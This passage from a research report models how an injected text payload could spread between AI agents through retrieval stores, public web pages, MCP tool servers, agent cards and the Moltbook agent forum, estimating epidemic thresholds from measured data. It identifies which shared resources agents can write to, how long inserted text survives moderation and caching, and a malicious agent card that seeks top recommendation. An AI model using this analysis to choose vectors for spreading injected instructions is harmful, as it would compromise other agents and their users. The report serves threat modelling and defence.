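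The Wyoming store gives each specialised agent its own search scope so that passages on other subjects don't crowd out the right ones. This cuts the number of passages searched by 65% to 98.5%. Permissions need similar filters because similarity search doesn't check them. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) mentions a production system that leaked documents belonging to another *tenant* (another customer on the same software). Such a leak adds read links between organisations that an analyst would otherwise treat as separate.

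These studies count searches of an index, and they do not cover how many people share each file in a workplace drive.

### Whether retrieval stores relay text

A store can relay a payload only if it indexes what agents write. An indexed document often has a single writer, and the resources' factor in R is then the average reader count of the agent-written documents. If the number of documents an agent writes is also unrelated to the number it retrieves, the two factors combine into

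R = T_w · T_r · a

where a is the average number of agent-written documents that each agent retrieves. To see why, suppose each agent writes m documents and there are L read links from agent-written documents to A agents. The resources' factor is L/(mA) and the agents' factor is m, so their product is L/A, which is a.

The formula no longer depends on hubs. In the skewed example with 10,000 agents, each agent retrieves five documents. If agents wrote 1% of what a search returns, a is 0.05 and a payload dies out even if it crosses every link. With 100 agents, each retrieves about 290 different documents, so at the same 1% share a is 2.9 and the critical value of T_w · T_r is about 0.34. If agents wrote half of those documents, the critical value falls to about 0.007. Frequent searching and a large share of agent-written text can therefore bring the critical value close to zero even without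 a heavy tail.

Hubs matter again if the agents that retrieve the most also write the most widely read documents. An agent that searches support tickets and rewrites the company's list of common questions might do both. One such agent would act like the large shared resource in the earlier example.

The university system has three sources of documents: submissions from staff and department heads, uploads by authorised administrators, and public department web pages collected by crawlers. The assistant's answers are not a source, but one could enter the index if someone pasted it into a department's page and a crawler collected it. Language models tidy and split the documents before indexing, so models write much of the indexed text. But a model that processes each document in a fresh context cannot carry a payload from one document to another.

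Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested email assistants that can search a message from another assistant as soon as it arrives. Only one assistant reads each store, but an assistant that writes to many people puts its text into many stores.

Organisation-wide stores like the university's thus mostly distribute text from people and websites, while stores that index agents' emails or reports can relay text written by agents. The data released with the university study, flashserve's *RAGPulse*, lists the passages retrieved for 7,106 requests in one week, with a conversation identifier for each request. An analyst could count how many conversations each passage entered, but could not tell which passages an agent wrote or calculate *a*, because the release replaces all text with identifiers.

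## Popular web pages as shared exposure for browsing agents

Agents at different companies rarely search the same retrieval store, but they can all open the same public web page. A page can relay a payload between them if some agents can edit it and many read it while the payload is there. The available studies measure how people divide their visits among sites, which sites AI systems cite and how many requests automated programs make. None of them counts the agents that read a particular page, so that number has to be estimated.

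### Popular sites and popular pages

Around 2000, Lada Adamic and Bernardo Huberman reported that the number of visitors per website roughly followed a power law. Ruth, Fass and colleagues (2022) gave a more detailed picture in *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web*, using data from several hundred million Chrome users who chose to share their browsing history. On Windows computers, the top site received 17% of all page loads, the top six received 25%, the top 100 just under 40% and the top 10,000 about 70%. Users' time was even more concentrated, with seven sites accounting for half of it, but page loads are the better guide for agents, which can read a page's text without spending long on it.

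Newer figures look similar. Xavier (2024), in *The Web unpacked*, attributes about a third of web traffic to 116 domains. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that google.com and youtube.com each account for about 14% of households' browsing time.

These figures describe sites, but a payload sits on a page. Google has the most page loads in 44 of the 45 countries that Ruth and colleagues studied, but people who search for different things see different pages. Suppose 10,000 agents each open one page of a forum, and let r be the number of readers per page. If they all open the same page, ⟨r²⟩/⟨r⟩ is 10,000. If each opens a different page, it is 1. If 1,000 open the same page and the others each open a different one, it is about 101. The forum has the same share of traffic in all three cases. A site behaves like one resource only if the same text appears on all its pages,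 as a banner or a list of recent comments might.

### Training crawlers, search crawlers and live fetches

Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic for many websites, sorts AI crawlers by purpose. A training crawler collects text for building future models, so the text does not enter the context of an agent working today. A search crawler puts text into an index, where a later query may retrieve it. A user-action crawler fetches a page for a user's task, so the page can enter an agent's context at once.

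Live fetches make up a small part of AI crawling. According to TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, fetches triggered by user actions made up 3.7% of requests from verified AI crawlers in the third quarter of 2026, twice their share a year earlier. Search crawling made up about 8.3%, roughly six times its share a year earlier. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 were for training and more than 36% came from crawlers with mixed purposes.

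Cloudflare's 2025 data allow a rough comparison with human traffic. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that people made 43.5% of requests for web pages that year and AI bots other than Googlebot made 4.2%. PPC Land's *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* reports that user actions made up 2% of AI bot activity in September 2025. These figures imply about one live fetch for every 500 page requests by people. At that ratio, a page that people opened a million times in a week would have had about 2,000 live fetches. The ratio is an average over very different sites, and it has probably risen since.

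Cloudflare's statement that more than half of Internet traffic is now non-human is weak evidence about agents, because it includes every kind of bot. In the 2025 figures, non-AI bots alone made 47.9% of page requests.

Website operators' counts may also miss some agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) notes that Cloudflare documented undeclared crawlers that used generic signatures to evade blocks, and that Amazon threatened legal action over Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, because Comet did not identify itself. Caching lowers the counts further, since a website records only one request if a search service fetches a page once and supplies the stored copy to 1,000 agents.

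### What agents read

Comet's usage data cover 100,000 randomly chosen people who used the browser agent between July and October 2025, and count only requests for which it controlled the browser or acted in another application. Google's document editors accounted for 12% of these requests, email services for 11%, LinkedIn for 9%, YouTube for 7% and Amazon for 3%. These five entries total 43%, compared with 25% of page loads for people's top six sites, although "email services" combines several sites.

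Comet's activity was probably much more dispersed across pages than across sites. The two largest entries consist mainly of private documents and mailboxes, so agents working for different people would seldom see the same text there. Concentration also varied by task, with the top five sites taking 97% of requests about videos but only 28% of requests about managing accounts. The data exclude enterprise users and ordinary web searches, and early users of a new browser may not be typical.

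For public pages, the best evidence comes from AI search systems, which retrieve pages and cite some of them in a written answer. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same 120 questions to ten systems in March 2026 and collected 17,211 citations. The share of citations going to the 20 most cited domains ranged from 20.5% on DeepSeek to 70.8% on Wenxin. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), 25 domains received 23.8% of citations. Wikipedia received the most of these, 15.2%, or about 3.6% of all citations.

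Human browsing looks more concentrated than this only if we include the top site, which is almost certainly Google and which people use largely to find other pages. Without it, the next 99 sites account for about 28% of the remaining page loads. Far fewer domains account for a similar share of AI search systems' citations, so these systems seem to concentrate their reading of public sites more than people do. The comparison is loose because human browsing also includes games, films and social media, and because AI systems can read pages without citing them.

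### What concentrates agents' reading, and what spreads it out

#### Search ranking

A search engine offers a person about ten results, and different people may choose different ones, while an AI search system may use only a few. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent 11,000 real search queries to several systems, including GPT-4o-mini with web search, which they call Search GPT. Search GPT cited a median of three sources. Wikipedia appeared in 81% of Google's ordinary result lists and in 49% of Search GPT's answers. But if it appeared no more than once in each list or answer, it made up about one in twelve of Google's results and roughly one in six of Search GPT's citations. The queries were mostly requests for information, which favours an encyclopedia, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model.

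Liu and colleagues found that ranking can also keep a page from being read at all. They published matched articles on sites that AI search systems often cited and on sites they rarely or never cited. The articles on often-cited sites appeared in answers first in all five comparisons. Even 40 articles on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week.

#### Identical models

*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) compared the news sites that 12 models cited in more than 24,000 conversations with users. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two models divide their citations among sites in the same proportions, models from the same provider scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different providers scored between 0.11 and 0.58. The similarity within a provider may come from a shared search service rather than the models, since the study could not separate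 the two. Either way, a thousand agents from one provider would tend to read the same sites, while a thousand from several providers would read a wider range.

The ten systems that Liu and colleagues tested also differed in which domains they cited most. On average, two systems' top-20 lists shared only about seven domains. Some of the differences are related to ownership. Baidu owns Wenxin, and 24.4% of Wenxin's citations were to Baidu's domains, almost 14 times the share in the other systems.

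#### Shared caches

A cache can keep many agents reading the same version of a page even after the page has changed. Liu and colleagues deleted all their test articles after 11 days, but Doubao, ByteDance's assistant, kept citing deleted pages until the test ended four days later. The researchers attribute this to cached pages or to indexes that the systems had not yet refreshed.

#### Personal tasks and longer searches

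Agents' reading overlaps less when their tasks depend on their users. An agent that compares flights for one family opens pages that few other agents need on the same day. The Comet data support this for documents and email, but they do not show how much agents' reading overlaps within public sites.

Systems that consult more sources also reach sites that are less popular. For the same 120 questions, Grok cited 52 sources per question and 2,325 domains in total, while Qwen cited about 6.5 sources per question and 247 domains. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Search* that people visited more distinct websites after they began using language models, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns people's own browsing from 2019 to 2024.

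### How much of this reading agents could influence

A publisher's page usually cannot relay a payload unless it shows readers' comments, because only the publisher can change the main text. Encyclopedias, forums, code repositories and review pages accept text from the public, so an agent with an account may be able to write there.

Liu and colleagues found that ordinary users could publish on 8 to 19 of the 20 domains each system cited most, with an average of 12.7. If those domains received citations in proportion to their number among the top 20, they accounted for 13% to 45% of all citations, depending on the system.

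| Reading measured | Estimated share on sites open to the public | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Comet requests, 2025 | About 30% | LinkedIn, YouTube, Amazon, Instagram, Google Maps, X, GitHub and Facebook |
| Citations by ten AI search systems (Liu and colleagues) | 13% to 45% | The top 20 domains only |
| Citations by Search GPT (Huang and colleagues) | Roughly 16% to 27% | Wikipedia alone, then all reference sites |
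| Citations by Google's AI Overviews (Huang and colleagues) | 8.5% to about 19% | Social media and forums, then with reference sites added |
| Citations by 12 models (Yang) | At least 10% | Social media only |

A reasonable range is therefore a tenth to just under half. The upper figures may be too high because some pages on these sites come from publishers, and the reference category includes closed sites such as Britannica. The lower figures leave out smaller forums, code repositories and reviews. The kind of site cited also varies by search tool. Social media and forums supplied 8.5% of citations in AI Overviews but only 0.1% in Search GPT, which relied much more on reference sites.

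People who can post on a popular site cannot necessarily change its popular pages. A new forum thread begins with no readers, however many people visit the forum. Opening an issue on GitHub does not change the project's front page, which may have far more readers. A Wikipedia article is closer to a shared document because new text appears on a page that people already read, though Wikipedia restricts editing on some articles. The reader–writer mixed moment must therefore be calculated from counts for individual pages.

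More agents now have tools that let them write to web pages. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) estimates from downloads that tools for changing external environments rose from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. The increase came mainly from general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent operate a browser. Such an agent could post a comment, but download counts don't measure how often this happens.

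The share of text written by agents matters as much as the share of sites that would accept such text. If widely read pages do not attract more agent writers than other pages, the formula for retrieval stores, R = T_w · T_r · a, also applies here, where *a* is the average number of agent-written passages each agent reads. Suppose an agent reads 100 web pages before its operator resets it, and 30 of them are open to the public. If 2% of those 30 pages contain a passage by another agent, *a* is 0.6 and a payload dies out even if it crosses every link. If 20% do, *a* is 6 and the critical value of T_w · T_r is about 0.17.

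### Moderation and the lifetime of inserted text

Moderation can stop a text before it appears or remove it afterwards. Liu and colleagues tried to open accounts and publish harmless posts on 22 platforms in April 2026. On 18 of them, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Some platforms relied on other controls. Reddit, for example, required new accounts to build a reputation score before posting freely, and its communities were strict about deleting posts.

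A live fetch can expose an agent to a text as soon as it appears, but search takes longer. Most of the systems that cited the test articles took from one day to more than five days to do so, although one system in a separate test cited a new post within an hour. A moderator who removes a text on the day it appears may therefore prevent many exposures through search, but not those from live fetches before the removal.

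Removal works differently on different sites. On an encyclopedia, any editor can restore the earlier version of an article, and more people are likely to notice a bad edit if the article is popular. On a forum, a post usually stays until its author or a moderator deletes it, and a search engine may keep sending agents to an old thread that people no longer visit.

If 1,000 agents a day read an article, a payload that an editor removes after ten minutes reaches about seven of them, while one that stays for a week is read about 7,000 times. If a search system copies the article during those ten minutes and supplies the old version to a quarter of the readers for four more days, that copy adds about 1,000 reads, more than 99% of the total. How quickly search systems refresh their copies can therefore matter more than how quickly moderators act.

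## Concentration among tool servers and agent directories

Agents reach web pages and much else through tools. If 10,000 agents use the same GitHub tool, whether it connects them depends on what they share. "Popular tool" can mean a *package* that many users install, an *endpoint* that many agents call, or the *service* behind the tool, such as a code host, a chat system or a database.

### Packages, endpoints and services

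A package is code that each user downloads and runs. One popular MCP package connects an agent to Blender, a program for making 3D models. *MCP in Practice* (Rosenblat, Strauss and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Social Science Research Council, says this package works without an internet connection. If 10,000 agents use it, they run 10,000 separate copies, and nothing that an agent writes in one copy appears in another. An analyst who counted the package as a single shared resource would wrongly record each agent as connected to the other 9,999.

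When a server's maintainer rewrites a tool's description, the new text enters the context of every agent whose user installs the new version. This passes text from one agent to others only if an agent wrote the update, which is increasingly plausible. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of MCP servers created in February 2026, up from 6% of those created in January 2025.

Suppose each agent uses five packages, and a single coding agent maintains each package. The formula for retrieval stores, R = T_w · T_r · a, then applies with a = 5, so the critical value of T_w · T_r is 0.2. A very popular package lowers this value only if more agents work on it than on other packages, which is likely. But people often review code before releasing it, which makes T_w small.

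An endpoint runs at one network address for all its callers, but it connects them only if it returns to one caller what another wrote. For example, a hosted notebook connects the ten agents that edit it, but a hosted unit converter doesn't connect its callers, even if it has a million of them.

Text usually persists in the service. An agent can comment on a public GitHub issue through a local package, a hosted endpoint or a browser, and other agents can read the comment by any of these routes. But they read it only if they open that issue, so GitHub is too large to count as one resource. Suppose 10,000 agents work in 1,000 repositories, ten in each, and read only their own repository's comments. The resources' factor in R is then 9, whereas counting all of GitHub as a single resource would make it 9,999.

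A package that runs locally can also draw text from a shared service. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports three packages from one developer whose remote backend inserted advertisements from the same ad network. Many servers are a layer over an existing service. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites a Zuplo survey in which 58% of people building MCP servers were wrapping existing APIs, the interfaces through which programs use a service.

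### Concentration in stars and downloads

The best-known figures on concentration are based on stars on GitHub, where developers publish code, and downloads from npm and PyPI, the main package registries for JavaScript and Python. Rosenblat and colleagues counted the stars of 2,874 MCP servers. Stein identified 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers and matched 3,854 of those servers to download records.

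| Measure | Share of the most popular servers | Share of the top 10% | Lowest possible ⟨d²⟩/⟨d⟩² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars, 2025 | Top 10 servers: 45.7% | 88.3% | 62 |
| npm downloads, to February 2026 | Top 1%: 79.3% | 93.1% | 63 |
| PyPI downloads, to February 2026 | Top 1%: 42.9% | 74.5% | 20 |

In the last column, which is calculated here from the published shares, d is a server's number of stars or downloads. The ratio would be 1 if all servers were equally popular. The values are minimums because the calculation treats servers within each band as equally popular. If download counts were reader counts, these distributions would be uneven enough to lower a threshold considerably.

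However, stars and downloads are poor measures of how many readers a server has. Developers use stars to bookmark a project or show appreciation, and a star applies to the whole repository, which may contain much more than an MCP server. Rosenblat and colleagues also left out some repositories, including those that contained several servers.

Download counts measure installations, so a company that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every coding task could download the same package a thousand times for one agent. The counts also exclude copies from private mirrors and caches, as well as hosted connectors, such as those that users switch on in a chatbot. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers try out.

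Only three of the ten most-starred servers depend on a single cloud service, according to Rosenblat and colleagues: GitHub, Framelink (which passes on Figma designs) and Context7 (which supplies software documentation). The most-starred server, Browser Use, controls a web browser. The pages its users open are shared resources, but an analyst who already counts web pages would count them twice by also counting the browser tool.

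### Hosted endpoints

Researchers have counted hosted endpoints far more thoroughly than the callers of those endpoints. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues collected 332,130 remote MCP endpoints from registries, directories, certificate logs and other public traces. Of these, 101,363 let an outsider connect and list what they offered, and 159,724 required credentials.

Such counts depend heavily on the search method. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed about 640 live servers, and *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) confirmed 7,973, according to Pouryousef and colleagues. Many endpoints are short-lived. In *Exposed by Design*, 193 of 464 servers were unreachable about three days later. A payload on such a server disappears with it unless the text is stored in a service that stays online longer.

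Most of the usage figures that companies have released describe growth. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 reached 98 times their January level. Resend, an email-sending service, passed a million MCP calls in a month. Daily MCP users at Railway, a software-hosting company, grew by more than 500% between July and August.

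None of these figures counts readers. A million calls a month could come from 1,000 agents making 1,000 calls each or from 100,000 agents making ten each. Even the number of callers would not show how many read the same record. Smithery, a registry that also hosts servers, publishes use counts that include hosted servers, but Stein used them only as a check because they had no monthly breakdown. Software and IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery, compared with 90% of npm and PyPI downloads, so the downloads somewhat overstate developers' share.

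#### One hosting company, many separate servers

Sohail (2026) reached 76 remote servers for *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* and found 65 of them (85.5%) on Cloudflare's network. The sample exaggerates this concentration because 56 of the 76 servers came from Smithery, all on Smithery's own hosting domain. If Cloudflare carried all 56, it carried only nine of the other 20.

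An outage at Cloudflare could disconnect thousands of tools at once, but two servers on its network do not return each other's text. Hosting shares are therefore some evidence about correlated failures, but almost none about transmissibility or the number of contacts.

#### Shared text behind separate endpoints

Conversely, endpoints on different networks may return text from the same source. Pouryousef and colleagues identified 173 ad networks aimed at AI agents, any of which could in principle place one advertiser's text in many servers' results. So far this seems rare. Of the 226 servers that returned advertisements, only four returned any that the researchers could trace to an upstream service or third-party content. The true number may be higher, because they could not determine who inserted 41.7% of the advertisements.

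### How many servers one agent uses

An agent that uses several servers can carry a payload from one to another. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, collected 8,060 valid servers and 341 clients from public marketplaces and found that 276 of the clients (80.9%) supported only one server connection. If these figures reflect how many servers each agent uses, most agents cannot carry anything between servers.

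But an MCP client is a component inside an application, not an agent. Guo and colleagues explain that the application creates a separate client for each server it connects to, so an assistant with five servers has five clients, each with a single connection. In the 80.9% figure, an obscure test project also counts as much as a client with millions of users.

There appears to be no repeat of this count from 2026, but other evidence suggests that agents now commonly use several servers. Nordic APIs reports that most MCP users in Zuplo's survey had between two and seven configured. The Agentic AI Foundation gives the example of a ChatGPT user preparing for a meeting, where the assistant may check a calendar, Slack messages, emails and Google Drive. If every agent reads and writes through each of its servers, two to seven servers per agent give a branching factor between 1 and 6 on the agents'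 side.

An agent with only one server can still pass text on. For example, an agent connected only to GitHub can read an issue in one repository and copy text from it into another. R depends on the number of records an agent reads and writes, which can be much larger than its number of servers.

### Agent cards and directories

In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) checked 36.1 million registered domains for the cards that A2A agents use to describe themselves. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The search would have missed cards on private networks and probably many on subdomains. Still, the public part of A2A seems small for a protocol that more than 150 organisations support.

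A card contains free text that an *orchestrator* (an agent that delegates tasks to others) may place in its context before choosing a partner. Two annotators judged 282 of the cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included a statement that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tasks.

In a contact network, an agent card is much like a web page with one publisher, so it mostly distributes text. Two agents are more likely to relay text once they start working together. *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) describes A2A as a point-to-point exchange in which returned outputs may pass to later agents.

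There seem to be no published measurements of how many agents read a given card or how often agents exchange tasks through A2A. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) timed searches in Agentverse, a directory of agents, and found that they took less than a fifth of a second on average. But the researchers sent all the requests themselves, ten per operation, so the test can't show whether a few agents receive most of the work.

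Directories of MCP servers are more numerous. Pouryousef and colleagues found 155 candidate directories, the largest of which listed 21,587 servers. A directory that agents search directly behaves like a retrieval store, because each search returns only a few descriptions. A directory that people browse to choose software affects which servers agents use, but its text may never reach an agent.

### Why a few tools attract most users

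#### Default connectors

Users don't have to find or install a connector that comes with their assistant. Stein notes that an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, and that Anthropic and OpenAI added ready-made calendar tools to their assistants in April and August 2025. Ready-made connectors probably send many agents to the same services, but no one has measured their effect on concentration. If users moved from packages to built-in connectors, shared endpoints would become more important, and download figures would become less informative because built-in connectors aren't downloaded.

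#### Official servers

Stein attributes 45 million of 78 million downloads (58%) to official servers, meaning those that registered companies such as PayPal, Google and GitHub publish. These servers supplied only about 5% of the tools. Their official status may not be the cause, since a company with a widely used service would attract many downloads anyway. Some unofficial servers are also popular, such as Blender and Framelink, which were both among the ten most-starred.

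#### Ranking and list order

Models often favour tools that appear early in a list. *BiasBusters* (2025) tested models on groups of tools that did the same job. Every model showed some bias, either fixating on one provider or disproportionately choosing tools listed earlier. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026), models choosing between tools that differed only in name often picked the first one listed.

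If software passes a directory's ranking straight to a model, the order could greatly affect which servers agents use. Suppose 1,000 agents can each choose from ten equivalent servers. If they choose at random, each server gets about 100 agents, but if they all take the first one listed, that server gets all 1,000. The effect is limited when people choose the servers in advance and an agent has only one for each job.

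Directories also don't share one ranking. Guo and colleagues found that 41.9% of projects appeared in more than one marketplace but only 6.9% in four or more, so a server at the top of one list may be missing from another.

#### Familiarity or fit?

*Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* changed one feature at a time and found that changes to the schema, the part of a tool's definition that specifies its inputs, had the largest and most consistent effects on which tools models chose. Names had weaker effects, which varied between models. The fixation on one provider in *BiasBusters* is nonetheless consistent with models choosing tools whose names they know from training.

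When the researchers renamed a tool's input from "to" to "recipient_id", models chose that tool only 1% to 10% of the time. When they renamed it "receiver", models chose it 35% to 51% of the time. Neither new name appeared in the users' requests, so simple word matching doesn't explain the difference. The models seem to choose tools based on whether their inputs fit the request, so a new server with well-described inputs could compete with a well-known one.

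### Private servers, logins and tenants

The main obstacle to very large hubs may be that much of MCP's use takes place inside companies. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, argues that most public MCP servers have few or no users and that most users are at companies, where outsiders can't see them. A private server cannot connect agents at different companies unless another channel links them. But it may be an important hub within one company. If every employee's agent uses the same server to read and update the same customer database, internal use is more concentrated than it appears from public data.

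Login requirements also limit who can use an endpoint. About 48% of the endpoints that Pouryousef and colleagues found required credentials. In Sohail's sample, 53 of the 56 servers on Smithery's platform required them, compared with 10 of the 20 from the official MCP registry, which suggests that the choice of platform often determines whether a server requires a login.

A login doesn't by itself separate users. Two agents can each log in to a code host under their own user's account and still read the same public issue. Per-user authorisation restricts an agent to what its user may see, so it prevents contact between agents through private records but not through public or shared ones.

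Tenant isolation separates each organisation's data from that of other organisations. A chat service may handle messages for thousands of companies on the same machines but show each company only its own messages. A record can then have no more readers than the largest company has agents. This limit is low if every customer is small, but a single customer could run 50,000 agents that all read one announcement channel.

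The stateless version of MCP, released in July 2026, does little to isolate agents from a payload that reaches them through stored text. Each request now carries the information needed to process it, so a server no longer has to remember earlier requests. But a comment that an agent saved in a database last week is still there for other agents to read.

### Which hubs can relay an agent's text

Enough tools allow writing that agents could in practice relay information through them. Rosenblat and colleagues found that the most popular servers in nearly every category supported both reading and writing. The exceptions were finance and database search, where read-only access was common. In Pouryousef and colleagues' census, 32% of the tools on open endpoints were not read-only, and the status of another 16% was unclear. Agents that share a tool with read and write access are not necessarily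 in contact, since one may write to a record that the others don't read.

| Popular item | What its users share | Can it relay agent-written text? |
|---|---|---|
| Local package, such as the Blender server | Updates | Only when a maintainer's agent writes text into an update |
| Documentation server, such as Context7 | Documentation for the same software | Only if agents write the documentation |
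| Public code host, such as GitHub | Public issues, comments and files | Yes, among agents that use the same records |
| Company chat, documents or database | Channels, files or records | Yes, usually within one company |
| Email-sending service, such as Resend | The system that sends the mail | Yes, but only to the recipients, whose inboxes are the resources |
| Browser tool, such as Browser Use | Nothing except the pages they open | No, though some of the pages can |
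| Hosting company, such as Cloudflare | Machines and network connections | No, unless one customer's data leaks to another |
| Directory entry or agent card | A description of a tool or agent | Only if agents submit or edit it |
| Remote agent with one memory for all clients | The agent's memory | Yes, between any of its clients |

The remote agent could connect more users than anything else in the table, but only while it keeps one memory for all its clients. The same condition applies to the shared support agent in the email example.

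Public code hosts are the clearest existing case in which agents from different organisations can read and write the same text. Their effect depends on how unevenly agents divide among projects. In the example with 10,000 agents in groups of ten, suppose 500 of them instead work on one popular project. The resources' factor then rises from 9 to 33.5, and about three-quarters of the 33.5 comes from the popular project. Like the large resource in the earlier example with 1,000 agents, the project would mainly cause a single burst in SIR, here of up to 500 infections.

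## Measured networks of agents that message one another

Forums and messaging networks built for agents record who answered whom or who agreed to communicate. These records give some evidence of which agents read one another's text, which download counts and lists of endpoints don't show. The largest of these forums and networks is Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026. Only agents may post there, although people can watch.

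### How large are Moltbook's hubs?

Price and colleagues linked Moltbook accounts that had posted in the same community. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-Based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) and *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead link each commenting account to the account it was answering. Their findings about the largest hub seem to differ widely.

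| Study | Data | Links counted in the degree | Median | Mean | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sodano and colleagues | 39,924 accounts and 1.54 million comments, no dates given | Incoming only: accounts that commented on the author's posts | 6 | 14.4 | 1,031 |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | 22,021 accounts, English posts up to 4 February 2026 | Incoming and outgoing, from comments and replies to comments | 5 | 19.0 | 16,879 |

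The two studies' maximums, 1,031 and 16,879 links, differ mostly because the studies count links differently. Li, Ma and colleagues list incoming links separately for the most influential accounts, and the highest count is 1,244, close to the other study's maximum of 1,031. The account with 16,879 links almost certainly got them by commenting on thousands of other accounts' posts. Sodano and colleagues' data contain at least one similar account, which wrote 120,969 comments, or 8% of all comments, while the median account wrote one.

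The two means are also closer than they look. Halving 19.0 gives 9.5 incoming links per account, compared with 14.4 in the other study, which has about three times as many comments and so probably covers a longer period.

The archives may be incomplete. In *Fast Response or Silence*, Eziz (2026) analysed an archive of Moltbook's first week that contains 223,317 comments. The archive that Li, Ma and colleagues used has 496,921 comments for about the same week, although both contain roughly 120,000 posts. An analyst therefore shouldn't combine the mean degree from one archive with the largest hub from another.

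Sodano and colleagues fitted a power law with exponent 1.53 to the incoming links, starting from degree 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the fit and the data was about 0.19, whereas chance alone would produce less than 0.01 with about 40,000 accounts. The fitted curve also implies a median degree of 2 instead of the observed 6, and hundreds of millions of commenters for the most popular account. Sodano and colleagues themselves conclude that the network is not strictly scale-free. The distribution is very uneven, but the power law fits too poorly for its exponent to be used to estimate a threshold.

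#### Hubs that do not last

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built a separate network of comments and replies for each day. They ranked accounts by PageRank, which gives a high score to accounts that receive attention from other high-scoring accounts. The leading accounts' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days, and different accounts led on different days.

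This is compatible with the large hubs in the other two studies. A network that pools weeks of comments combines links from days when different accounts were prominent. PageRank also depends on the comments an account receives, so an account that writes 100,000 comments may not rank highly. And the top account's share can fall without it losing readers. If the forum grows tenfold and the account keeps its 1,000 commenters, it can still pass a payload to as many accounts as before.

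The daily networks are the better guide if operators reset their agents every day, and the pooled network is better if agents keep what they read for a month.

### What a comment shows

A comment is evidence that the commenter read the post, so a payload can travel from the post's author to the commenter. The links in these studies point the other way, from commenter to author. Reversing them does not change the directed branching factor, because it depends on the product of each account's incoming and outgoing links.

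Even this evidence isn't certain, because a script can paste the same sentence under thousands of posts without a language model reading any of them. An account with more than 100,000 comments may well be run by such a script.

Agents mostly read posts without commenting. The archive that Li, Ma and colleagues used had about seven upvotes for every comment. If most of those votes came from agents that had read the post, the comment network omits several readers for each one it includes. Agents that read without voting or commenting leave no public trace.

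Comment links also omit contacts within a thread. Suppose 100 agents comment on one post. The study records 100 links to the post's author, but later commenters may also have read the earlier comments. If every commenter read all the earlier ones, there would be another 4,950 contacts from earlier commenters to later ones. Treating the thread as a resource with its own readers and writers would include these contacts.

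It is less clear whether authors read the comments they receive. Eziz found that most comments never received a direct reply and that replies usually arrived within seconds. This pattern could arise because agents seldom return to a thread, because the site hid older comments, or because operators ran their agents in batches. An agent can also read a comment without answering it.

Li, Li and Zhou tested whether reading a post changed what an agent wrote afterwards. They took an agent's 20 posts before a comment and its 20 posts after it, and measured how similar each set was to the post it had commented on. On average the similarity didn't change, and the results looked much the same for randomly chosen posts from the same day. Ordinary posts therefore seem to have little influence on what their commenters write about. A payload could still spread, because an agent can copy one sentence without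 changing the subject of its next 20 posts.

### Two thresholds from the same forum

Neither study reports the moments needed to calculate a threshold, but Li, Ma and colleagues list the incoming and outgoing links of their ten most influential accounts, which is enough to bound the threshold for their network. Multiplying the two counts for each account, summing the products and dividing by the network's 209,504 links gives about 18. The other accounts can only add to this, so the branching factor is at least 18 and the SIR threshold is at most about 0.055. A random directed network with the same number of links per account would have a threshold of 0.105.

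One account, eudaemon_0, contributes 14 of the 18. It had 1,244 incoming and 2,368 outgoing links, so it read many accounts and had many known readers. SelfOrigin had 752 incoming links but only two outgoing ones, and contributes less than 0.01.

This calculation assumes that text passes only from authors to commenters. If authors also read the comments they receive, text can cross each link both ways, and the account with 16,879 links would by itself raise the branching factor to about 680 and lower the threshold to 0.0015 or less. In SIR, the lower threshold would again mainly describe one large burst. The two results differ by a factor of almost 40, and public comment records can't show which applies because they don't record whether authors read the comments.

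In Sodano and colleagues' data, 99.9% of accounts belong to one connected group if the direction of links is ignored, but the largest group in which every account can reach every other by following the links contains 33.5%. With direction still ignored, removing the 1% of accounts that had commented on the most authors shrank the largest connected group to 75% of the network, while removing the 1% with the most commenters left it at 98%. Accounts that comment on many authors therefore connect much of the network, but they can relay a payload only if they read the posts and someone reads their comments.

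#### Accounts, agents and people

These thresholds treat each account as one autonomous agent, but Li, Ma and colleagues warn that the agents may not be fully autonomous. If a person writes an account's posts, the account can introduce a payload but will pass one on only if the person chooses to. Removing such accounts would lower the branching factor, especially if people were steering the most prominent ones.

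Duplicate accounts can have the opposite effect. Ten accounts that one operator runs from a shared memory form a single agent, and merging them raises the branching factor just as merging mailboxes does. Accounts with separate memories should be counted separately, even if they belong to the same operator.

The number of registrations is not a reliable count of agents. Moltbook had more than 2.6 million registered agents by 12 February, but the two comment networks have 22,021 and about 40,000 accounts.

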